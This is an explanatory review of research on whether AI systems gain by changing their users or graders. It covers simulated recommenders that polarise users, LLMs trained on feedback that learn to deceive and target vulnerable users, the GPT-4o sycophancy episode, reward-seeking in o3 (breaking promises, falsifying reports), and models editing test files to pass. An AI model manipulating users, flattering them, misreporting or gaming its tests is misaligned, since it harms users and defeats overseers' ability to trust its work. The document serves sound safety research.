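A recommender can gain by changing its users' opinions only if the posts it shows affect their opinions and their opinions affect its score. Researchers have studied both links in simulations and, more recently, tested the first on thousands of real people. A simulation can show which kinds of training lead a system to exploit the effect of posts on opinions, but it can't show that the effect exists in real people, because the programmer decides how simulated users react.

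### How an outer training loop can reveal a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that change their own future inputs. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks could do this by making users' interests more predictable, or by driving away the users who are hardest to predict. They distinguish three properties of an incentive:

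- It is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance.
- It is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the learner really behaves that way.

The path test only shows whether an incentive could be present. To find out when an incentive that is present becomes revealed, Krueger and colleagues built a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice.

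| Agent's previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the agent's reward in the next round by 1. The researchers trained agents to maximise only the current reward, which gives them no incentive to change their future inputs, so the agents should have defected.

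With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. It ranks learners by their reward in the last round before each replacement. In that round, a learner that has been cooperating gets 0 and one that has been defecting gets −0.5. The outer loop therefore tends to copy cooperators, even though the ordinary training inside it favours defection. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate.

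This happened even when the outer loop compared learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest the reason is that an agent cooperating now was probably also cooperating a moment ago, so it is still receiving the benefit. The same correlation misled Q-learning without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time, though only when the researchers gave it a particular starting state and an artificial first memory.

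A second test showed the same pattern. A system had to predict two random numbers that were both zero on average, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable in the next round. Systems trained in the ordinary way learned to guess zero, while those trained with population-based training often learned to guess above 0.5, which made the current prediction worse but the next round easier.

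An analyst who read only the agents' reward and training objective would draw a diagram with the current reward as the only utility. The outer loop adds a later reward, which creates a path from the agent's choice through its next situation to its score. A company creates the same path when it chooses among trained recommenders by the clicks they get from real users.

### Moving learners between environments

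Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the outer loop is less likely to copy the one that cooperated. Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every round, in which learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

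The remedy failed in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender learned to predict which article each user would click. By design, showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return.

Adding the outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and usually only one type remained after a few hundred steps. Some of this could have happened because the recommenders were better, so the researchers compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, the outer loop caused less change than ordinary training, and above that it caused more, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders exploited the incentive.

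Context swapping made no clear difference to how much these recommenders changed their users. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting, because the copies of the user population diverge and a good recommender for one may be bad for another. A real company would have the same difficulty if it rotated recommenders between countries.

The simulation also shows why a diagram of a recommender may need a node for who uses the service. If the diagram includes only users' opinions, it won't show that the recommender can raise its score by driving people away.

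### A recommender that learned to polarise simulated users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) drew a diagram for a recommender that learns to get as many clicks as possible over a series of posts. The recommender sees only a record of past posts and clicks, but they argue that the diagram also needs a node for opinions the record doesn't capture. In their example, Alice and Bob click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

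With this node added, the diagram has a path from a post, through the user's hidden opinions, to later clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when a recommender influences those opinions to get more clicks. User tampering is learnable if it would raise the expected reward. A recommender exploits it if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if posts didn't affect opinions.

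They then trained a Q-learning agent to choose 30 posts in a row from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. They made two main assumptions about the simulated users:

- Each user has a fixed probability of clicking on posts from each source, unless the recommender changes it.
- Each post from the opposing side multiplies a left-wing or right-wing user's probability of clicking on their own side's posts by a random factor that averages more than 1. The probability can't rise above 0.75, and centrists don't change.

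It doesn't take much polarisation to make tampering worthwhile under these assumptions. The "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing posts and 0.1 for the others. Thirty left-wing posts would therefore get 12 expected clicks. If the first post is right-wing and multiplies the 0.4 by $p$, the total is

$$0.1 + 29 \times 0.4p = 0.1 + 11.6p,$$

which is more than 12 if $p$ is above about 1.026. An opposing post would only have to make the user 2.6% more likely to click on left-wing posts.

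The agent learned a strategy with three phases. For a left-wing user, it began with mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which helped it identify the user's politics. It then showed mainly right-wing posts, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed left-wing posts, which the user now liked more. It did the reverse for right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked. It used the same strategy on users whose preferences had not appeared in training.

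Kasirzadeh and Evans infer from this pattern that the agent exploited user tampering. The pattern is strong evidence because the middle phase makes little sense unless the posts change the user. Training a second agent on users who never change would test their definition directly.

A simpler policy earned similar rewards by choosing the first ten posts at random and then sticking with whichever source had done best. The agent still learned to polarise users each time the researchers retrained it. The simpler policy may have benefited from polarisation too, since about three of its ten random posts would have come from the opposing side.

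The strategy depends on the assumption that opposing posts harden people's views. Kasirzadeh and Evans based that assumption on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, but field experiments have found that exposure to the other side can either increase or decrease polarisation. If opposing posts softened users' views instead, the middle phase would lose clicks both while it lasted and afterwards.

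### Language models trained on simulated user feedback

Chatbots can also learn from what their users like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In each of four settings, they arranged for some harmful behaviour to earn good ratings.

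| Setting | What tended to earn a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful wish the user already had | Encourage the user to act on it |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky choice | The user making the harmful choice | Leave out the drawbacks |
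| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree even with extreme views |

The model had behaved well in almost all of these settings before this training, but it began to misbehave within a few rounds. Models from another family, Gemma 2, learned similar behaviour.

Only some of the four settings involve the path that represents manipulation. In the therapy and political chats, the user rated a single reply, and the model got a good rating by agreeing with what the user already wanted or believed. The reply might have changed a real person, but that change could not have affected the rating, so this is flattery more than manipulation. In the booking setting, the model got good ratings by giving the user a false belief or a reason to change their plans. In the advice setting, it influenced the user's choice, which affected later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this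 setting was unrealistic, because the simulated users had good experiences after making harmful choices.

It also seems unrealistic that every user of a therapy chatbot would reward harmful encouragement, so the researchers repeated that experiment with only a small share of vulnerable users. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. When they made up only 2% of users, the model still learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It also did so when the descriptions identified the vulnerable users by something other than gullibility.

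The test for a control incentive doesn't depend on what a system observes about a user, but in this experiment those observations determined which users were harmed. Williams and colleagues point out that models usually have no information about the paid annotators who rate them, so the models can learn tricks that work on annotators in general but can't target individuals.

The safeguards they tried had mixed results:

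- **Adding safety examples to the training data.** This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. However, it improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could make a harmful model look safe.
- **Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data.** This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking setting it stopped the model from lying about bookings, and the model learned to discourage users from booking instead.

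Tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ at all. The tests didn't include the kinds of user who triggered the behaviour.

These experiments used small models from 2024 and no real users. Williams and colleagues reply that their result matters as long as a few real people would reward harmful answers. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators. Extending the conversations to ten turns did not make the behaviour much worse, although longer conversations should in theory give a model more opportunity to manipulate someone. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so a better training method might give a different result.

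### Changing the feeds of real users

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main results, published in 2023. Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. Neither did removing reshared posts or showing people less from sources that shared their politics.

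Later experiments did find effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one in summer 2023. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down on X in summer 2024. Stray and colleagues used a similar extension to test five new ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X.

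| Experiment | Participants | Time with changed feed | Change | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206 who used the chronological feed | About 7 weeks | Algorithm switched on for about half | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759 who used the algorithmic feed | About 7 weeks | Algorithm switched off for about half | No significant effect |
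| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 | 7 days | Fewer hostile posts for about half | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 | 7 days | More hostile posts for about half | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Five new algorithms | Polarisation 0.03 standard deviations lower |

Stray and colleagues found, among other things, that the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one fell by about 1.5 degrees. People rate how warmly they feel on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

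These experiments are good evidence for an arrow from posts to political attitudes, at least on X. Researchers assigned the feeds at random, so a common cause of posts and attitudes can't explain the results. The average effects are small, though, and the estimates for single experiments are imprecise. For instance, the 95% confidence interval for the first of Piccardi and colleagues' results runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

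The evidence for the second arrow, from attitudes to the platform's score, is much weaker. In their 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent on X. Stray and colleagues found that their algorithms reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. These changes don't show that attitudes affect use, because a new ranking also changes how interesting the feed is, which the diagram represents with an arrow straight from posts to clicks.

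Researchers could separate the routes by giving two groups of users different feeds for several weeks and then showing both groups the same posts. If the groups clicked differently, the earlier posts must have changed something about the users that affects clicks. That change might be in habit or mood rather than opinion, so the researchers would also need to survey the users.

Gauthier and colleagues' data may show such a lasting change. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of its posts from conservative accounts would have been about 60% higher than if they had never switched. But people may have followed those accounts because they discovered them through the algorithm, not because their opinions had changed.

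### Why a null result doesn't justify deleting an arrow

Each experiment tests only a few changes under one set of conditions, which is not enough to show that an arrow is absent. An analyst who had only the Meta results might delete the arrow from posts to opinions and conclude, without enough evidence, that the recommender has no incentive to manipulate users.

An experiment's result can depend on which change the researchers make. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on shifted people's views, but switching it off did not shift them back. They think this happened partly because people kept following accounts that the algorithm had shown them. That could also explain the Meta result, since that experiment switched the algorithm off for people who had already been using it. However, Gauthier and colleagues' two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment,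 so differences between the people may partly explain why the two changes had different effects.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a blog post about Stray and colleagues' experiment, offers another explanation, which is that the Meta experiments may have tested the wrong changes. Showing people more posts from the other side is different from choosing posts that both sides would value. A recommender that searches millions of possible sequences of posts could also find influential ones that no researcher has tried.

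The result can depend on what researchers measure and when. Switching X's algorithm on changed people's views about policy, Ukraine and the investigations into Donald Trump, but had no detectable effect on which party they supported or how they felt about each party. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and about 4 points less sadness, out of 100, while they were using X. These differences were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment. If the researchers had asked about emotions only at the end, they would have missed the arrow from posts to mood, and mood could still affect clicks during a visit.

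Detecting small effects requires very large samples. If researchers randomly divided people into two equal groups and surveyed them only once, at the end, they would need about 43,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, the unrounded size of Stray and colleagues' result. Stray and colleagues managed with fewer partly because they also surveyed people beforehand. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, and they expect the effects would be larger if a platform also changed feeds on phones.

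An average effect can also be small when a few people are strongly affected. If an algorithm moved 2% of users by a full standard deviation and did not affect anyone else, the average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations. That is smaller than the effect Stray and colleagues found, but the 2% could be the people a system had learned to target. The average could also be near zero because users moved in opposite directions.

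A null result still puts a likely upper limit on the average effect. An analyst could keep the arrow and record that limit beside it, along with the population, the change tested and the length of the experiment. Whether the limit is low enough to dismiss manipulation depends on how many later clicks a changed opinion could bring.

### Why influence doesn't prove exploitation

These experiments show that the choices X's algorithm makes affect people's views. It would be a mistake to conclude that the algorithm manipulates its users, because the results would look the same if the effect on their views were a side effect.

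Gauthier and colleagues found that posts in the algorithmic feed had several times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. The algorithm also showed more conservative posts and far fewer from news organisations. A system that predicts only whether someone will react to the next post could produce this pattern if activists' posts get more reactions than news reports. Such a system would change people's opinions even though the change did not serve its objective. The platform's owner might also have wanted certain content to appear more often, which would be a different objective.

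The same applies to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), which found that Twitter's ranking amplified hostile political content that users said made them feel worse. But people often react to things that upset them, so hostile posts could rank highly even if they had no lasting effect on anyone.

Piccardi et al. and Stray et al. chose how to rank the posts in their experiments. Nobody trained those rankings to take advantage of changes in users' opinions, so the results cannot show whether a trained system would learn to do so.

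Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition suggests that the evidence needed is a comparison between the trained policy and the one that the same training would produce if posts didn't change opinions. Researchers can make that comparison in a simulator, but a company can't make it with real users because it can't stop posts from affecting them. The company could instead compare a recommender trained to maximise immediate clicks with one trained to maximise clicks over several months. Carroll and colleagues note that the longer period would let the second recommender shift users gradually.

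If the second recommender got fewer clicks at first because it showed posts that change opinions, and later got more clicks from the people whose opinions had changed, that would be evidence of exploitation. The company would have to rule out more harmless explanations for the difference, such as the second recommender learning not to bore people. It could also check whether the second recommender showed those posts only to the people whose opinions were easiest to change, as the simulated chatbot singled out vulnerable users.

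## Experiments on whether language models pursue their grader's approval

Every incentive diagram needs a utility node, but training reward may be the wrong choice for a trained language model, because the model may pursue something else that earned the same reward. For example, Friedl and colleagues' honest agent and evaluation simulator can earn the same rewards in training while having different goals.

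Recent experiments have tried to tell such models apart by changing what they believe about their grader, the process that scores their outputs.

### A change of reward at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI added to the others it uses in training. OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

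This looks like a mechanism edge from the grader to the policy, since OpenAI changed the scoring rule, retrained the model, and got a different policy. But the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, which may have contributed to the difference. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment".

OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model also seemed to like it. That trial used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so we would expect a model that had learned to win approval by flattery to pass. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users' response was positive.

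None of this shows what GPT-4o was pursuing. It could have learned to be agreeable without representing ratings at all.

### Reward-seeking and reward-hacking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test, or a monitor watching a deployed system.

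Reward-hacking, unlike reward-seeking, means getting a high reward by doing something the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each without the other. An agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points, which is reward-hacking, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. A language model might notice that it could cheat on a coding test, but decide not to because a grader would probably catch it. That model is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking, and its behaviour looks good.

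Researchers can sometimes detect reward-seeking by reading a model's written reasoning, but this method misses some cases. In tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues therefore measure how a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

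### Training in opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues had two reasons not to state the grader's wishes in the prompt, which would be the simplest way to change a model's beliefs. First, the beliefs they wanted to instil were false and often silly, such as that OpenAI's leaders insist on a particular way of writing loops, and a model would probably not believe them just from reading a prompt. Second, a capable model might recognise the prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' wishes because it thought graders would reward that, so a reward-seeking model looked like one that cared about users.

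They instead fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, written as if the belief were true. The documents described what people or graders preferred but never showed a model acting on those preferences, because a model trained on such examples might have just copied the behaviour.

Most of the experiments used three choices of coding style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. At first the researchers changed the models' beliefs about only one party's preferences, which gave ambiguous results. If a model learns that the grader prefers double quotes and starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like double quotes too. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership did make this kind of inference. It read documents about a fictional EU law on coding style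 and concluded that the leadership must support the law.

The final method therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single quotes, and the other copy learns the reverse. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half about each party. Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often a copy uses style $f$ when it has learned that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative. The gap between the two copies is

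$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues usually report the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate $R$ with $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

### Checking the method on models with known targets

To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Each version should side with its own target if the method works, and on short Python tasks all three did. For example, when the researchers set the grader's preferences against users', the version trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 percentage points on one coding style.

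On three other sets of coding tasks, the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership still favoured their targets, but the one trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to that version's training than to the measurement. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training hadn't fully overcome that. When asked directly, the version trained to please users chose them as its target on 82% of questions, while the other two chose theirs on 99% and 94%. The user-trained version had still moved towards users compared with the original model.

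This is useful evidence that the method can tell targets apart, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers acknowledge that a small amount of fine-tuning probably gave these models surface habits rather than deep preferences, so a preference developed over a long training run might behave differently.

### Broken promises in o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3's capabilities without safety training. The researchers tested six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They included EU law as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code.

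On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more at later checkpoints, against each of the other three parties. The gaps between those three changed much less. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about promises, but the evidence was mixed on two other sets, one of them a standard collection of programming exercises.

Two of these checkpoints also faced the promise task, which has higher stakes than the choice of quotation marks. In this task, a model needs a certain tool to finish its coding assignment, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The model can then finish the assignment only by breaking its promise. The documents for this task concerned whether the grader and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty or task completion.

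| Checkpoint | Broke promise when the grader rewarded completion and leadership wanted honesty | Broke promise when these were reversed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high under the first belief as under the second for the late checkpoint, and about twice as high for the early one. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

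The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, so that belief didn't make it less honest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made both models more honest in general.

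Most of these figures come from a single fine-tuning run per condition. When the researchers repeated one coding-style condition five times on a smaller model, the rates differed by at most about six points, though the runs shared most of their documents and so probably understate the true variation. Six points is small compared with a gap of 78 points, but it makes the early checkpoint's 16 points less certain.

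Later checkpoints might also be better at absorbing documents, or reason for longer and so be more likely to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the rise. The gaps between the other parties changed little, which is further evidence against these two explanations, since a better memory should have helped with those documents too.

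### Reward hackers and a failed replication

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks with a flawed reward. Both had learned to pass the tests by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version. They used short Python tasks and one coding style, and averaged the gap in the grader's favour across the grader's three opponents.

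| Model | Original | After learning to reward-hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents didn't mention editing test files. A model that had learned only to edit test files would have had no reason to change how it wrote lists to suit a grader. The result suggests that reward-hacking training taught the models, especially gpt-oss-120b, a broader tendency to do what the grader rewards.

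*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method used on o3 to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but the o3 evidence is also limited, because it comes from a single training run.

The failure is hard to weigh because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method gave reliable results. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the recipe doesn't suit it. Models also sometimes recalled the documents when asked but not while working on a task.

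### How a trait spreads in training

If reinforcement learning does make models more reward-seeking, a likely reason is that working out what the grader rewards helps a model score well on almost every task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about these pressures have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers compare and test them with measurements.

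An equation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), inspired by population genetics, describes how fast a trait spreads. Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction $\pi$ of a model's attempts, and those attempts score better than the rest by an average of $g$. If $L$ is the log-odds of the behaviour and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe, then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi).$$

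A behaviour that never appears can't spread, and a rare one spreads slowly at first. When a behaviour appears in 1% of attempts, $\pi(1-\pi)$ is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 when it appears in 50%. A related equation for the reward, with its constant fitted to one training run, predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

The equation also suggests why more varied training might favour reward-seeking. Suppose a model trains equally on $n$ environments, and in each one a habit that helps only there appears in 10% of attempts. Reward-seeking appears in 1% of attempts, but it helps in every environment, by as much as the local habit does. Each habit grows in proportion to $0.09/n$, because only one in $n$ attempts takes place in its environment. Reward-seeking grows in proportion to 0.0099, because every environment reinforces it. At first, the habits grow faster if there are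 five environments, but reward-seeking grows faster if there are ten or more. If reward-seeking started out ten times rarer, it would need about ten times as many environments to outgrow the habits.

This calculation makes the generous assumption that what a model learns in one environment carries over fully to the others. *Physics of RL* gets a similar result from a more careful toy model, in which sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant however rare it is initially. The boundary where it becomes dominant is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

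The o3 experiment fits this account but doesn't test it, because the researchers compared earlier and later checkpoints of one run rather than separate runs that differed in how varied their tasks were.

### Which arrow the experiment tests

Changing the grader's scoring rule during reinforcement learning almost always changes the policy, as the GPT-4o update illustrates. The diagram therefore has a mechanism edge from the grader to the policy. Højmark and colleagues test more narrowly whether a model that has learned about a new rule will adapt to it before receiving any reward under that rule.

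The late o3 checkpoint seems to pursue its grader's approval, at least on these tasks. But nobody changed a real grader, so the model was responding to its own beliefs about the grader. Those beliefs could be wrong, as they are for the coding agent that edits a results file the grader never reads.

The method also differs from leave-one-out discovery, which changes one thing and holds everything else fixed. Here the two copies differ in what they believe about both parties. As a simplification, suppose that learning the grader's preference shifts the log-odds of a style by $a$ in the preferred direction, and learning the users' preference shifts them by $b$. With $c$ as the starting point, the two copies have log-odds of $c + a - b$ and $c - a + b$, so the gap is

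$$2(a - b).$$

A positive gap means the grader's wishes count for more than the users'. Unless the model deliberately defies users, it also means that $a$ is above zero and the arrow from the grader exists. But a gap of zero doesn't mean there is no arrow, because $a$ and $b$ could be equal and above zero. The rise over the o3 run is also ambiguous, because the grader's wishes may have come to matter more, or everyone else's may have come to matter less by about the same amount.

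The researchers could settle this by teaching a third copy of the model that both the grader and users prefer single quotes. They could then compare it with the copy that learned that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single quotes. The two copies would differ only in their belief about the grader, and the gap between them would be $2a$.

The arrow may also exist only in some settings. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and most of their tasks were short programming exercises. The same model might need one utility node when it writes code and a different one when it chats.

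### Approval as an end or as a means

Even if the arrow exists, it may not be a terminal edge, meaning one that comes from something the model values for its own sake. A model might pursue approval to protect some other goal, for instance because it expects developers to retrain it if it scores badly. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both cases, and their experiments don't distinguish between them.

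In an incentive diagram, approval would be the utility node if the model valued it for its own sake, and a chance node if the model used it to get something else, such as keeping its current goals. The path test would find an incentive to influence the grader's verdict in both cases, so an analyst worried about reward tampering should worry about either. If approval stopped having consequences, a model that valued it would still try to earn it, while a model that was using it would have no further reason to behave well.

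Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect models that seek reward for its own sake. A model that seeks reward only as a means needs extra reasoning to stop when reward no longer serves its long-term goal. Training never requires that reasoning, so it might fade. This is an argument about what training favours rather than a measurement.

Researchers could adapt the contrastive method to test whether a model seeks its grader's approval as a means or for its own sake. They could teach two copies of the model that the grader prefers double quotes. One copy would also learn that the company uses the grader's scores to retrain it, and the other that the company deletes the scores unread. If only the first copy switched to double quotes, approval would probably be a means. If both switched, the result would be harder to interpret. The second copy might value approval for its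 own sake, be following a habit from training, or not believe that anyone would compute scores and then delete them.

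## Reaching a conclusion from several possible diagrams

Researchers may still not know which utility node to draw after an experiment on a model's goals, and engineers are often unsure about several arrows too. Choosing the most likely diagram would hide this uncertainty. It is safer to keep every diagram that the evidence has not ruled out and check whether they all lead to the same conclusion.

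The following procedure is for drawing a conclusion about instrumental control incentives from several possible diagrams. Most of its steps come from published methods, but no study appears to have tested the whole procedure.

1. Choose variables that someone can measure and change, including the one the system might tamper with or manipulate.
2. Draw every diagram that the evidence allows.
3. Record the evidence for each arrow, and the reason for leaving out each arrow that could have been there.
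4. Run the path test on each diagram.
5. Report "no incentive" only if every diagram gives that result.
6. Otherwise, name the arrow or label that decides the matter and the experiment that would settle it.

Suppose a company is training a coding model, and an automatic grader scores the model's code by running tests on it. The engineers want to know whether the model has an incentive to tamper with the tests.

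### Choosing the variables

The diagram has five nodes: the task, the code, the test files, the grader's score and the benefit to the user. The code is the decision node, and it includes any commands the model runs while it works.

"Test files" has to mean the files as the grader reads them. The original tests, which the model may read before it writes any code, count as part of the task. If one node covered both versions, the diagram could have arrows in both directions between the code and the tests.

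Engineers can easily compare the test files with the originals and replace them. The benefit to the user is harder to measure. Engineers could use hidden tests, which the model never sees, but *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found three cases in which the coding agent Claude Code passed both the visible and the hidden tests with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem. Review by experienced programmers would be slower but probably more accurate.

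It can also be unclear whether something is a chance node or a decision. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) gives the example of a country's military strength, which looks like a chance node but is partly a decision if the country can build up its forces. Similarly, the test files are a chance node only if someone other than the coding model writes them. A model that writes its own tests could raise its score by writing easy ones.

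### Comparing the candidates

All the candidate diagrams have these arrows:

- task → code
- task → test files
- task → benefit to the user
- code → score
- test files → score
- code → benefit to the user

The diagrams differ on whether the code can alter the test files and on whether the model pursues the score or the user's benefit. Training on the score doesn't determine which of the two the model pursues, as the experiments on reward-seeking showed.

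| Can the code alter the test files? | What does the model pursue? | Path from code through test files to utility | Incentive to tamper with the test files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Score | None | No |
| No | User's benefit | None | No |
| Yes | Score | Code → test files → score | Possible |
| Yes | User's benefit | None | No |

One of the four diagrams has the path, so the engineers can't report "no incentive". They could rule out the incentive by showing either that the model's code can't alter the test files or that the model pursues the user's benefit. File access is much easier to check than a model's goal, so they should start by checking the arrow from the code to the test files.

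The last row also depends on the absence of two arrows to the user's benefit, one from the test files and one from the score. By the rule for decisive missing edges, either arrow would create an incentive. The first would exist if the user kept the test files and relied on them later, and the second if the user looked at the score before deciding whether to use the code. The engineers should therefore record why neither applies, perhaps because the company discards both the files and the score after training.

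"Possible" does not mean that the model intends to tamper. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives from intentions. An incentive concerns what an optimal policy could gain or lose through a variable, while an intention concerns why the agent chose its policy. The paper proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The three diagrams without such a path therefore rule out intentional tampering too.

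### Testing or removing the deciding arrow

To test the arrow, the engineers can run two programs with the same permissions as the coding model, only one of which tries to overwrite the test files. If the grader reads different test files in the two runs, the arrow exists. If the files are the same, the engineers have ruled out only one way of altering them and would still need to try others, such as replacing the whole folder or leaving a program running to edit the files later.

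Observing the coding model's behavior is not enough to determine which diagram is correct. In *EvilGenie*, agents were free to edit the test files, but OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, did not do so in any of 154 problems. An analyst with only those records might have deleted the arrow from the agent's actions to the test files, even though the researchers had deliberately made such edits possible.

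GPT-5 did edit tests in another experiment. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, and editing the tests was one of the four ways it cheated.

On a simpler set of tasks, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. A utility node's label may therefore be right for a model under one set of instructions but wrong under another.

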